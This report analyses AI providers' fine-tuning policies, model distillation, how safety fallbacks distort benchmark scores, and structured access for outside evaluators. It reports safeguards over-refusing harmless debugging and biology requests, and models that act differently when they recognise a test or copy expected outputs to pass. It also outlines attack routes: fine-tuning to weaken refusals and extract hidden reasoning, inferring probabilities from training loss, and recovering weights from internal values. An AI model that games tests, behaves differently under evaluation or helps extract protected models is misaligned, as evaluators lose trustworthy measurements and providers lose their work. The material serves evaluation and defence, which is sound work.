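| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and its mini version, for existing customers only, until January 2027 | GPT-5 and GPT-6 models |
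| Anthropic | Apparently nothing | All current Claude models |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite | Gemini 4 models |
| Amazon | Several of its own Nova models; open-weight models such as Qwen and gpt-oss | Claude; Llama 3.1 and 3.3 on Bedrock, since 30 September |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Open-weight models with 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters | Closed models from other companies |

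None of these companies gives distillation as the reason, and OpenAI's notice gives no reason. Tessl, a software company, argues on its blog that stronger models have reduced the need for fine-tuning, but notes that OpenAI was still recommending it to businesses in 2025. OpenAI also announced in June that it was retiring its evaluation platform and a tool for building agents, so the closure may be part of a wider cut in products. Google may still add tuning for Gemini 4. It took 11 weeks after general release to add tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and in early December the oldest Gemini 4 model in its notes had been out for less than eight weeks.

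Customers who depend on a tuned model can lose it before they can tune a replacement. In *When will supervised fine-tuning be available for Gemini 3.x models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer was running a service on a tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google planned to shut down on 17 June 2026. No Gemini 3 model could yet be tuned. Customers can reuse their training examples on a new model, but they have to pay for training again and repeat all the testing.

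Many customers now turn to open-weight models, often from the companies that US providers accuse of copying. In March, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) listed 12 models, ten of them from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Five of those ten were small models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. A US provider that withdraws fine-tuning to protect its models may therefore lose customers to its rivals.

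### How fine-tuning can help a copier

A model's refusals, including its refusal to reveal its reasoning, depend on the same weights as its other answers. Further training can therefore weaken them without the customer intending it, just as it can make the model worse at tasks it wasn't tuned for. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that Thomson Reuters found simple LoRA tuning improved models on the chosen tasks but made them worse at others.

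A copier could try to cause this damage on purpose, then ask the tuned model for the reasoning that the original withholds. Google's supervised method leaves the model's thinking tokens out of training, so the customer can't train on the hidden trace directly. But the tuned model may no longer refuse to repeat its reasoning in an answer.

The training figures can leak information too. The loss is the average negative log probability of the tokens in the customer's example answers. If a batch contained a single one-token answer and the service reported a loss of 0.40, the model gave that token a probability of e^−0.40, or about 67%. The customer would then have a log probability that the ordinary API may not return.

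Averaging the loss over many tokens hides a change in the probability of any one of them. In a batch of 10,000 tokens, halving the probability of one token raises the average loss by 0.69 / 10,000, or about 0.00007. A service that requires large batches and rounds the loss to three decimal places will not show the change. This hardly affects honest customers, who mainly need to see whether the loss on examples held back from training has begun to rise, a sign that the model is memorising instead of learning.

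Reinforcement fine-tuning produces many answers that the customer may be able to save. One of Google's options sends the model's answers to a scoring program on the customer's server. With 300 prompts, eight answers to each and 50 rounds of training, that server would receive 120,000 answers. These would be less useful to someone copying the model than answers to 120,000 different questions, but monitoring of ordinary queries might not cover them. Google also lets customers run their scoring code in a closed environment on its platform, which keeps the answers there if the code can't send them out.

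### Distillation with permission

Many customers, like people who copy models, want a cheap small model distilled from a large one. A provider can sell this as a service by running the distillation itself and hosting the small model. The customer gets lower running costs, and the provider keeps the weights, sees what the small model is used for and earns money from it.

Google also lets customers distil larger models into open-weight ones. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes tuning a small model, such as a version of Llama 3.1, on a larger model's outputs. Educative's *Fine-Tuning Options on Bedrock* lists distillation as one way to customise a model on Amazon's platform. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning* still links to guides on distillation, but the last step, training the small model, is a fine-tuning job, and OpenAI is ending those jobs in January.

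Keeping the small model on the platform doesn't fully protect the provider, because someone can still query it and train another model on its answers, as with any hosted model. The small model's specialisation limits what they can copy, since a model trained to summarise insurance claims is a poor source of answers about programming. The arrangement also doesn't suit customers who have to run their model offline or who don't want to depend on one company.

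Customers who use a model's outputs to train another model elsewhere have to check the source model's terms. A ban on building competing models allows a hospital's triage tool, while Anthropic's broader rule requires permission for it. A provider could make its terms clearer by publishing a short list of permitted uses, such as classifiers that output one of a fixed set of labels. Allowing these classifiers carries very little risk for the provider because they can't write answers for a copier to collect.

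Customers can also avoid the question by having their models learn from an open-weight model or from their own experts. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) reports on a method in which a model learns from its own responses, guided by expert demonstrations. The method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy at using software tools from 42.9% to 70.6%, compared with 63.2% after ordinary supervised training on such demonstrations.

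### What a check on the data can miss

Screening training data catches obvious abuse at low cost, and it can stop a job before the provider spends anything on training. But examples that look harmless individually can together teach a model harmful behavior, and people who want to evade screening can choose such examples deliberately. Even an honest customer's data can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests as a side effect, and no content filter would catch this because the data contains nothing objectionable.

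Filters also reject legitimate files, such as a poison control centre's records of overdoses or a security company's records of attacks. The customer can't fix a rejected file without knowing which examples caused the problem, but identifying every one would help an attacker find the filter's limits. A reasonable compromise would be to show the broad category of the problem and let a verified customer ask for human review.

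The provider should therefore test the trained model too. OpenAI appears to do this. Another forum thread describes a tuned model that failed OpenAI's safety evaluation, although a model trained on exactly the same data had passed earlier. Either training varied between runs or OpenAI had changed the test. In either case, checking only the data would have given the same result both times.

A test for leaked reasoning should allow a few successful attempts. Even on GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.9% of attempts on the current request succeeded in OpenAI's tests. Suppose a provider made 300 independent attempts on each tuned model. If it rejected every model with at least one success, it would reject 93% of models whose rate was still 0.9% after the customer's training. If it rejected only models with seven or more successes, it would reject about 2% of those unchanged models and still catch 99% of models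 whose rate had risen to 5%. The provider would also have to vary the attempts, because customers could otherwise train a model to pass the ones they knew.

### Choosing among the safeguards

| Option | What the customer gains | What can still leak | Who loses out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screened data | A free choice of task | Behaviour taught through harmless-looking examples | Hospitals, security companies and others with sensitive but lawful data |
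| Restricted training goals, such as fixed labels | A dependable tool for one job | Very little | Customers who need a new skill or a writing style |
| Adapters that stay with the provider | A tuned model with no hardware to manage | The tuned model's answers; training figures | Customers who must work offline |
| Evaluation before release | Freedom to train on anything that passes | Weaknesses that the test doesn't look for | Customers with tight deadlines or unexplained failures |
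| Verified customers | Fewer limits on data and methods | Whatever a dishonest or hacked customer takes | Students, small companies and people without accepted documents |
| Steering by logits | Different choices from an unchanged large model | Logits, if the customer can see them | Customers whose task requires knowledge that neither model has |
| Open-weight models | The weights, privacy and no forced retirement | Nothing from the provider's closed models | Customers who need the strongest closed models |

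Steering needs some explanation. The simplest form is logit bias, the setting that helped researchers extract model parameters. A more powerful form trains a small model on the customer's data and applies what it learned to the large one:

z = z_large + (z_tuned − z_small)

Here z_small and z_tuned are the small model's logits before and after training. Suppose a large model gives "routine" a logit of 2 and "urgent" a logit of 1, so it chooses "urgent" 27% of the time. If training lowers the small model's logit for "routine" by 1 and raises its logit for "urgent" by 1, the combined logits become 1 and 2, and the share of "urgent" answers rises to 73%. The large model's weights never change, but its refusals can still weaken, because the small model's shift applies to every word. The two models also need the same vocabulary, and the provider has to run all the calculations, because otherwise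 the customer would see the large model's logits.

For a strong closed model, the best basic arrangement is for the provider to keep the adapter and test the tuned model before release. Data screening is an easy first check. Customer verification makes most sense for riskier features, such as reinforcement fine-tuning with the customer's own scoring server. A small business that only wants to sort emails into folders should not need it.

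### A hospital's choice

A hospital that receives 2,000 patient messages a day might want software to mark the urgent ones. It might have 5,000 past messages to train on and prefer not to send patients' words to an outside company.

The hospital can't use OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which has been closed to new customers since May, and it apparently can't tune Claude at all. It could tune Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google runs the jobs in US or European data centres and lets customers of its tuning service control the encryption keys. But the messages would leave the hospital, the tuned model would stay with Google, and the hospital would have to repeat the work when Google retired the base model. Google also charges more to run tuned Gemini 3 models than ordinary ones.

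Instead of fine-tuning a model, the hospital could give a strong model written instructions. At 1,000 tokens per message and an illustrative $15 per million tokens, this would cost $30 a day, or about $11,000 a year. A weaker hosted model might be adequate for a fraction of that, but with either model the messages would still leave the hospital.

A small open-weight model suits this task better. Together AI's *How to train your own Jev for $17*, from September 2026, shows customers how to train a classifier based on Qwen3.5 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. At 16 bits per weight, a model that size takes up about 8 gigabytes, so the hospital could run it on one computer with a good graphics card. Getting worse at other tasks, which troubled Thomson Reuters, hardly matters for a model that does only one.

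The $17 figure comes from a company advertising its own service, and covers a job whose data and method are ready. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) gives a figure of $426, which may be more realistic. For that price, another AI model, Inkling 2 Small, wrote the tests, prepared the data, compared training methods and tuned the same Qwen model in four and a quarter hours. The tuned version's prediction error on new data was about 15% lower than the original's, according to Thinking Machines Lab, which makes Inkling.

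Labelling the messages would probably cost more than either. At 30 seconds each, 5,000 messages would take a nurse about 42 hours. A strong model could label them for under $40, at 500 tokens each and the same illustrative price, which is why honest customers want to train on a large model's answers. The hospital could ask Anthropic for permission, use a provider whose terms allow it, or run a larger open-weight model on its own computers. Nurses should still label at least 1,000 messages themselves and keep these for testing, not training. A small model will repeat the large one's mistakes, and a test that used the large model's labels wouldn't reveal them.

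Training through an outside service would send the messages to that service once. Thinking Machines Lab promises that customers own their data and that the company never trains on it. It also offers private network connections. The hospital could also remove names and dates before sending the messages, or train the model on its own machine, since an adapter for a model this small doesn't need a data centre.

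The choice would be harder if the hospital wanted software to draft replies to patients, because a 4-billion-parameter model might write fluently but make medical errors. The hospital could then tune Gemini and accept Google's conditions, or pay more to rent a much larger open-weight model, which would also run on someone else's computers.

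## Keeping independent evaluation valid

A hospital choosing a model can't test every candidate itself, so it relies partly on scores from independent evaluators. Those scores help only if the hospital gets the model the evaluator tested. When a provider blocks some of an evaluator's requests or sends them to a weaker model, the score may count blocked questions as wrong answers or combine results from two models.

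Claude Fable 5 is the best-documented example. In June 2026, several evaluators reported that they couldn't fully test it. Most of the refusals they met came from Anthropic's biology and cybersecurity safeguards, so their results illustrate how blocking or rerouting requests for any reason affects a score, but don't measure the effect of the defences against copying.

### How refusals changed Fable 5's scores

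Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, evaluated Fable 5 before its release with Opus 4.8 as the fallback. Opus took over on about 8% of the tasks in the company's Intelligence Index, mostly science questions, and the published score of 64.9 includes its answers. The fallback rate was 9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, but only 2% on GDPval-AA, a set of real-world work tasks.

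*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Fable scored 93.18% when Opus answered the questions Fable refused. Counting those refusals as failures cut the score to 55.56% and moved Fable from second place to 94th. The gap means that Opus correctly answered about 38% of the test's questions after Fable refused them. Because Opus did so well on those questions, the combined score barely reflected the refusals.

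Vals AI's overall index fell only slightly, from 75.14% to 74.92%. That is reassuring for a law firm, but a biology laboratory needs to see the GPQA result.

On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable outcomes, the evaluators reported that Fable refused about 35% of tasks. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. The combined rate was 22.0%, which implies that Opus took over on about 15% of tasks. If Opus had taken over on 35%, the combined rate would have been 21.0%. The evaluators may have counted refusals and takeovers differently.

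The evaluators also had to look for the takeovers, because Claude Code, the Anthropic software they used, recorded them in a separate log and not in the answer. Anyone who read only the answers would have credited Fable with Opus's work.

### What the model can do and what a user receives

Evaluators can justify two scores for a model like this: a capability score, which measures what the model can do with its safeguards off, and a delivered score, which measures what a user gets with them on.

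Suppose a test has 100 questions. The model answers 80 and gets 72 right, and its safeguards block the other 20. A weaker fallback model gets 12 of those 20 right. With the safeguards off, the original model would get 15 of them right.

| Method | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: safeguards off | (72 + 15) / 100 | 87% |
| Delivered, with fallback | (72 + 12) / 100 | 84% |
| Delivered, without fallback | 72 / 100 | 72% |
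| Blocked questions left out | 72 / 80 | 90% |

There are two delivered scores because some users have fallback and others don't. The 90% leaves out the questions that the safeguards blocked, which were harder in this example, so it is neither a capability score nor a delivered score.

Leaving out blocked questions can also change which model ranks first. Tessl compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both completed, and Fable led 92.9 to 92.0. The comparison excluded 26 tasks that Fable refused and Opus finished. Counting those as zero would lower Fable's score to about 90.3. Opus would stay at 92.0 and take the lead if it did as well on those 26 tasks as on the rest.

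An outside evaluator usually can't turn the safeguards off, but can work out the range that contains the capability score. In the invented test, the model would score 72% if it failed every blocked question and 92% if it got them all right. The range is useful only when the safeguards block few questions.

Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) includes one benchmark where a fallback model helped with few tasks and another where it helped with most. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, a fallback model helped with 23 of 267 tasks. Fable passed 211 without help, so its capability score was between 79% and 88%. On SRE Bench, a fallback model helped with 195 of 262 tasks, and Fable passed 28 of the other 67, or 42%. The delivered scores were 22.9% with fallback and 10.7% without, and the capability score could be anywhere between 11% and 85%.

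*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* objects that a score without safeguards describes a model the public can't use, while a score with them goes out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier. Both points are right, but the two scores have different uses. Customers need the score with safeguards. Someone judging how dangerous the model would be if an attacker got past its safeguards needs the score without them, because a low score with safeguards could make a dangerous model look harmless.

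Providers' own results need the same labels. Interconnects pointed out at the launch that the public might not get the performance shown in Anthropic's published scores for Fable. Two days later, Anthropic corrected several charts in its system card that had labelled Fable's results as those of Mythos 5, the same underlying model without Fable's extra safeguards.

### How later versions were tested

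Fable 5's delivered scores soon went out of date. Anthropic withdrew the model and later re-released it under the same name with a new cybersecurity classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the model's score on APEX-SWE, a software engineering test, fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Nearly all the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults in running software, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. The model's score on office work hardly changed. Mercor attributes the drop to the classifier. This is plausible because the classifier flagged harmless debugging requests, but Mercor didn't test the new version with the classifier off.

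Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes an August update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Vals AI's GPQA score of 55.56% therefore probably understated the performance Fable users got two months after its release.

Anthropic may need to change its safeguards within hours to block a new attack, and customers benefit when it fixes false positives quickly. But an evaluator can't tell from the model's name that the safeguards have changed.

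Evaluators have reported their use of fallback more clearly since June. In September, Vals AI published results for Fable 5.1 with and without fallback. Artificial Analysis tested the same model with Anthropic's default fallback and reported that the fallback produced about 4% of the output tokens. In November, Artificial Analysis labelled Fable 5.2 "Max, Default Fallback" on its page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

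The reported rates still aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis counted tasks in June and output tokens in September, while Anthropic's launch figure of under 5% was a share of sessions. If the classifiers mostly block short questions, fallback can affect 8% of tasks but only 4% of tokens.

Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, ran Fable 5.1 on its release day. On one test, the model refused 49.3% of tasks in a harness called Pi but 16.8% in Claude Code. On another, it answered 7 of 100 tasks. Outside the biosecurity tests, most refusals came partway through a task, typically after four commands. One reason may be that Anthropic's classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, according to the Anthropic help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*.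 A harness that opens a data file at a different point, or shows the model more of it, could therefore change the score.

### Private questions and data retention

Evaluators keep some questions private so that companies can't train models on them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, uses hidden questions so that scores reflect "generalization rather than overfitting to public tasks". When it tests a commercial model, it must send these questions to the provider's API, and it requires every provider to agree not to keep them.

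By contrast, Anthropic required every Fable 5 user to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests, though it offered to publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Other evaluators held back their private questions too.

Keeping prompts lets a provider review an account's past activity if the account later looks suspicious. A provider can also keep prompts without training on them. But evaluators can't verify how a provider uses its stored data, and if a private test question leaks, they can't make it private again.

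An evaluator without a special exemption can test a model on part of its private question set and then retire those questions. From a set of 400, it might use 100 each time, so it could do this only four times. If the model gets about half of the 100 right, the standard error is 5 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for the whole set. A sample of 100 is therefore large enough to show a large improvement but not to rank two similar models.

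The problem didn't recur with every later model. ARC Prize published verified scores for Claude Opus 5 in July, including 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private questions. Biology questions were also less of an obstacle. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that they don't trigger fallback in Opus 5 as they did in Fable 5.

### Where protection against copying interferes with tests

Some anti-copying measures can also block evaluators' prompts. Many test prompts ask a model to work in a scratchpad before answering, or to fill in a field called "reasoning". Copiers use similar prompts, and Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists scratchpad instructions and reasoning fields as common causes of a "reasoning_extraction" refusal. This category has no recommended fallback, so the test question may go unanswered.

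Anthropic suggests asking for a short explanation instead, but a score from a reworded prompt isn't directly comparable with older models' scores on the original. An evaluator who changes the prompt should also run at least one older model on the new version.

The scale of a test can also make it look like copying. Running the Intelligence Index on Fable 5.2, for example, produced 275 million output tokens. If the provider blocks the account halfway through, the evaluator has only partial results, but these are still a fair sample if the questions were asked in random order. Silent changes to answers are worse for an evaluator than a block. Anthropic's abandoned silent safeguard, for example, would have left no refusals to count.

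An evaluator who sees a model's answer but not its reasoning may not know how the model reached that answer. Suppose a model is asked to repair a program, and the result passes every test. The full reasoning trace might show that the model copied the expected outputs from a file, but a summary might leave this out.

An evaluator who doesn't have the trace can test for such cheating by running each task with and without the file. If the model passes 90% of tasks with the file and 60% without it, the file probably accounts for the difference. This method works only for kinds of cheating the evaluator has thought of, and it doesn't show whether the model meant to deceive anyone.

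Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test, and made a substantive choice partly for that reason, in 43% of its audit transcripts, while Opus 5.5 did so in 36%. Anthropic measured this with tools that examine the model's internal activity, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement through an API. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Publishing the reasoning traces would help only partly, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it there.

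Copiers can see anything a provider shows evaluators through a public API. That is a good reason not to publish every trace, but outsiders then have to trust the provider's account of what the withheld traces contain.

**Edited conversations.** Researchers often change one earlier message in a conversation to see whether the model's next action changes. On Fable 5.2, the API rejects the edited conversation unless the researcher lets it drop the reasoning that followed the change. The edited version then differs from the original in two ways, and the researcher can't tell which difference changed the action. Removing the reasoning from both versions makes the comparison fair, but the researcher then learns only how the model acts without that reasoning.

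Anthropic's rules on reasoning traces vary by model and account, so a laboratory with a newer or unlinked account may also be unable to reproduce another laboratory's result.

**Terms of use.** To enforce its terms against building competing models, Anthropic uses a classifier that refuses some requests for help with frontier AI development. But evaluators need to know how well a model can do that work. Vals AI's RSI Index, for example, tests whether models can carry out AI research on their own. Fable 5.1 came first with 35.03%, but in its note on the result, Vals AI doesn't mention how many requests the classifier stopped.

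A provider may also want to stop evaluators from publishing the model's answers in bulk, since anyone could train on a public collection without opening an account. But others need to see some answers to check the grading, so evaluators could publish the result for every question with a random sample of full answers, and show the rest to reviewers on request. A ban on publishing scores would be much harder to justify, because it would let a provider suppress bad results without protecting its model from copying.

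### What to record and what to disclose

An evaluator's software may hide refusals unless someone checks for them. *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software Inspect, warns that a refusal typically scores zero, the same as a real failure. Inspect can instead stop with an error or record which model answered. Its fallback setting, which has another model answer after a refusal, works only with Anthropic's own API, so the same test may give a lower score through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

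In long conversations, an evaluator has to check which model answered each turn, not just count refusals. After one fallback, Anthropic's API may send later turns straight to the weaker model for about an hour, and those turns contain no refusal marker because Fable hasn't refused them. If the fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the refusal instead, so the time of day can affect a score.

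API settings can also affect evaluation results. The Decoder reports that OpenAI got a better result for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 with its latest API and two additional settings. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, accepts general-purpose settings that every API user can choose, as long as the settings and cost are clearly reported.

| What can change the result | What the evaluator should record | What the provider should disclose |
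|---|---|---|
| Fallback | The model that answered each turn; scores with and without fallback | Which model handles each kind of refusal |
| Refusals | The number and category, and the point in the task at which each occurred | False-positive rates by category, and whether they count requests, sessions or accounts |
| Updates | The date and time of every run | A dated list of changes to the model and its safeguards |
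| Access | The platform, harness, settings and age of the account | Differences between platforms and between old and new accounts |
| Hidden reasoning | Whether summaries were on, and any reasoning the API dropped | What summaries leave out; findings from its own checks of full traces |
| The test itself | Its version, the exact prompts and the number of attempts | How long it keeps prompts, who can read them and whether it trains on them |

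The list should include the test version because tests change as well as models. Fable 5 scored 64.9 on the Intelligence Index in June, when the index had ten parts, and 60 when Opus 5 came out, by which time the index had nine.

Anthropic doesn't publish its default fallback routing for each model. A provider shouldn't have to reveal how its classifiers work, but it could include a version number for its safeguards in every response. Evaluators could then tell whether two runs had tested the same system, and attackers would learn only that the safeguards had changed.

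## Giving vetted researchers deeper access

An evaluator can see from a version number that a model's safeguards have changed, but not what the model could do without them. To find that out, the evaluator needs access that ordinary customers don't have, and much of that access would be just as useful to someone trying to copy the model. A provider can support this evaluation and limit the risk of copying by giving the extra access only to a small number of people it has vetted, on terms it can enforce.

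In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) describes an approach between publishing a model and withholding it, in which the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets outsiders use it within limits. Preventing copies was part of the idea from the start. Under Shevlane's definition, quoted by Bucknall and Trager (2023) in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, the arrangement should stop users from evading its limits "by modifying or reproducing the system".

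### What each level of access reveals

Researchers usually sort access into black-box, grey-box and white-box levels, depending on how much of the model's inner workings they can see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list the tests that each level allows. The table combines their lists and adds the copying risk:

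| Access | What the researcher gets | What it can reveal | Copying risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Answers, with safeguards on | How the product behaves for customers | Answers to train on |
| Extended black-box | Full reasoning; safeguards off; a version without refusal training | What an attacker could do after getting past the safeguards; cheating that shows in the reasoning | Full traces to train on |
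| Grey-box | Log probabilities; some internal values | Rare behaviour; weaknesses that sampling misses | The hidden dimension and last layer; a richer training signal |
| White-box on the provider's machines | Any analysis or further training, but no copy of the weights | Inputs that trigger hidden failures; concepts the model represents internally; dormant abilities | The weights of whole layers, if the results are too detailed |
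| Full weights | The model itself | The same, without depending on the provider | The entire model, permanently |

The terms "grey-box" and "white-box" are not standardized. Charnock and colleagues count fine-tuning on a researcher's own data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. A contract should therefore list the permitted operations instead of relying on a label.

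Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests miss too much because evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. If 10,000 test prompts produce no failure, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.03%, but only for prompts of the same kind. A model with a backdoor, a hidden trigger phrase that makes it misbehave, could pass that test and still fail every time someone used the phrase.

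With white-box access, an evaluator can search for failures directly. Suppose an image classifier takes 1,000 numbers as input. An evaluator who sees only the outputs has to change the numbers one at a time to estimate how each affects the result, which takes 1,001 queries. An evaluator with access to the internals can get all 1,000 effects from a single backward calculation. The search is harder with text, but several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models.

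White-box access can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to flatter users' politics. An auditor who sees only the answers can only collect examples in which the model doesn't do this. An auditor who also sees the model's internal values can train a classifier on them to predict whether a user has come across as conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, the model probably isn't using that information. The strength of this evidence depends on the quality of the classifier, and Casper and colleagues accept that such methods are imperfect.

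*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box access, which it treats as the minimum for an informative audit. It points out that this access carries less risk than deeper access and lets auditors test the system as it would behave in practice. Bucknall and Trager likewise found that many evaluations required only querying a model, preferably after fine-tuning it. The researchers they interviewed disagreed about how soon methods for reading a model's internals would become reliable.

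For much of the work that ran into problems with Claude Fable 5, evaluators only needed to turn off the safeguards. A provider can therefore start with extended black-box access and grant deeper access when a particular question requires it.

### How much of the model deeper access exposes

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an unanswered question how each kind of access affects the risk of theft or duplication. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), based on work with 39 experts, rates the risk of model theft as medium for queries and high for reading a model's internals. It also gives access to training data a high rating, because a rival who learns how a model was made can build a similar one without copying it.

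The ratings are expert judgements, not measurements, and Google funded the project. The project nevertheless argues against blanket restrictions and for matching the protection to each kind of access.

A short calculation shows why reading internal values can be so risky. Many parts of a language model are linear layers, which multiply an input vector a by a matrix of weights W to give an output y. Suppose a researcher can see both a and y for 4,096 tokens, in a layer whose inputs have 4,096 entries. With the inputs side by side in a table A and the outputs in a table Y,

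Y = W · A, so W = Y · A⁻¹

provided that no input is a mixture of the others. About 3,000 words of text could therefore be enough to recover the layer's weights, apart from rounding errors. Unlike extraction from logits, this leaves no unknown matrix G, because the researcher sees the layer's inputs too.

Casper and colleagues similarly warn that sharing the products of weights and internal values could allow someone to reconstruct the model, though sharing a few weights may be harmless. A provider can reduce the risk by returning a result, such as the accuracy of the auditor's classifier, instead of the values behind it.

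### Ways to grant access without giving away the model

**Exemptions from classifiers.** A provider can switch off specific classifiers for a named organisation. For example, a biology evaluator needs an exemption from the biology classifier but not the distillation classifier, while someone whose test prompts ask for a scratchpad may need only the distillation exemption. The model may still refuse requests after a classifier is switched off, so some tests also need a version without refusal training. Limiting the exemption to one key, one network and a fixed period makes it less useful to a thief.

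Evaluators given a model's full reasoning under contract can search it for cheating that a summary might omit. Hurel and colleagues recommend a strict ban on "distillation-style" logging, but evaluators have to save responses to grade them. A more workable contract would allow storage, forbid training on the text and set a date for deleting it.

A cap on the number of traces also helps limit copying. Running 500 tasks five times each produces 2,500 traces, or about 0.3% of the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used for its distilled models. The cap gives less protection against narrow copying, since 6,000 question-and-answer pairs were enough to close most of the gap on one test of factual knowledge.

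Bucknall and Trager describe scoring, in which the researcher names the tokens whose log probabilities the API should return. This suits multiple-choice tests, where only a few tokens matter. If a project can name at most 100 tokens in total, its table of results has at most 100 rows, one per token. The table's rank can't exceed 100, however many prompts the researcher sends, so it can't reveal a hidden dimension of 4,096. The provider has to count tokens across projects, because 41 colluding projects could each name different tokens for the same prompts and combine their results into a table of 4,100 rows.

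**Analysis on the provider's machines.** In one design that Casper and colleagues discuss, the researcher writes the analysis using a mock model and mock data, then submits the code to run on the real model. The provider can inspect the code and the results before releasing anything. Casper and colleagues suggest letting a developer object to a particular request, for example because the results would reveal too much of the model, and having someone rule on the objection. That person should be independent, because a provider could otherwise block a test merely because it is embarrassing. Checking the code and results also takes staff time, which Charnock and colleagues identify as one of the main burdens of deeper access.

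Researchers who need to explore freely can work at the provider's offices, on computers that don't let them take data away. Casper and colleagues compare this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear facilities in person. Working on site is harder for a small research group that would have to travel.

Confidential computing aims to provide similar protection remotely. A processor runs an agreed program in a sealed area of memory, called a secure enclave, that even the computer's operator can't read. This can hide the provider's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's private questions from the provider. But the enclave releases whatever the program outputs, so both sides have to check the program first. Charnock and colleagues add that current enclaves need all parties to be online at once, and that privacy-preserving tools must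 become more efficient before they work reliably on large models.

**Zero data retention** protects an evaluator's private questions, but it conflicts with two protections that Hurel and colleagues recommend, session logging and reviews of query patterns. The provider could keep only the time and length of each request, while the evaluator keeps a sealed record of the rest. If the provider suspected copying, the evaluator would open that record in front of an independent reviewer.

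### Research access in 2025 and 2026

Existing arrangements vary widely in what they allow:

| Arrangement | Who gets access | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Government evaluators | Tested 30 models between 2023 and 2025; had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Government evaluators | Voluntary agreements with developers; a focus on national security since 2025 |
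| OpenAI's work with METR, which tests AI systems' abilities | An independent evaluator | Access to reasoning traces; a statement that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own |
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, from February 2026 | Vetted cybersecurity researchers | Identity checks in return for more permissive models; defensive security work only |
| Anthropic's arrangement with Ryan Greenblatt | One researcher at Redwood Research, a safety group | Employee-level access |

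Hurel and colleagues and Charnock and colleagues give the details of the first four, and the last appears in Future of Life Institute's *Supporting External Safety Research* (2025). OpenAI's statement to METR is the safest kind of disclosure because it reveals almost nothing that a copier could use, but METR has to trust that the statement is true.

Trusted Access for Cyber goes further in letting people use a less restricted model, but it is of little use to researchers who study deception or bias. Employee-level access is much more flexible but hard to extend to hundreds of people.

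Companies sometimes end research access for commercial reasons. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed OpenAI's public reinforcement fine-tuning service as a form of deep access. OpenAI is now closing fine-tuning to everyone.

Governments may also get access before other evaluators. A US executive order provides for a voluntary preview of some models for the US government before any other trusted partner sees them, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. The threshold for including a model is classified, so independent evaluators may not know when the government is ahead of them. If the release date stays fixed, they will also have less time to test the model before release.

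A forum post, *Model access for third-parties*, warns of a growing gap between what a laboratory's employees can use and what outsiders can. The post is concerned with research as well as testing, because outside safety groups also want the strongest models to do research for them. Research access is harder to protect against copying than evaluation access, which involves a fixed list of questions, because a research assistant produces long, varied and useful answers all day, much like the traffic of a distillation campaign.

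### Protection from bans and lawsuits

Most outside researchers use ordinary accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research. Midjourney repeatedly banned an artist who was testing whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. Without refunds, such bans can quickly cost a researcher hundreds of dollars.

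Longpre and colleagues propose two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under US laws against hacking and against bypassing copy protection. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to penalise their accounts, offer an independent appeal and restore access after a mistake. In return, researchers would protect other people's data, report weaknesses promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

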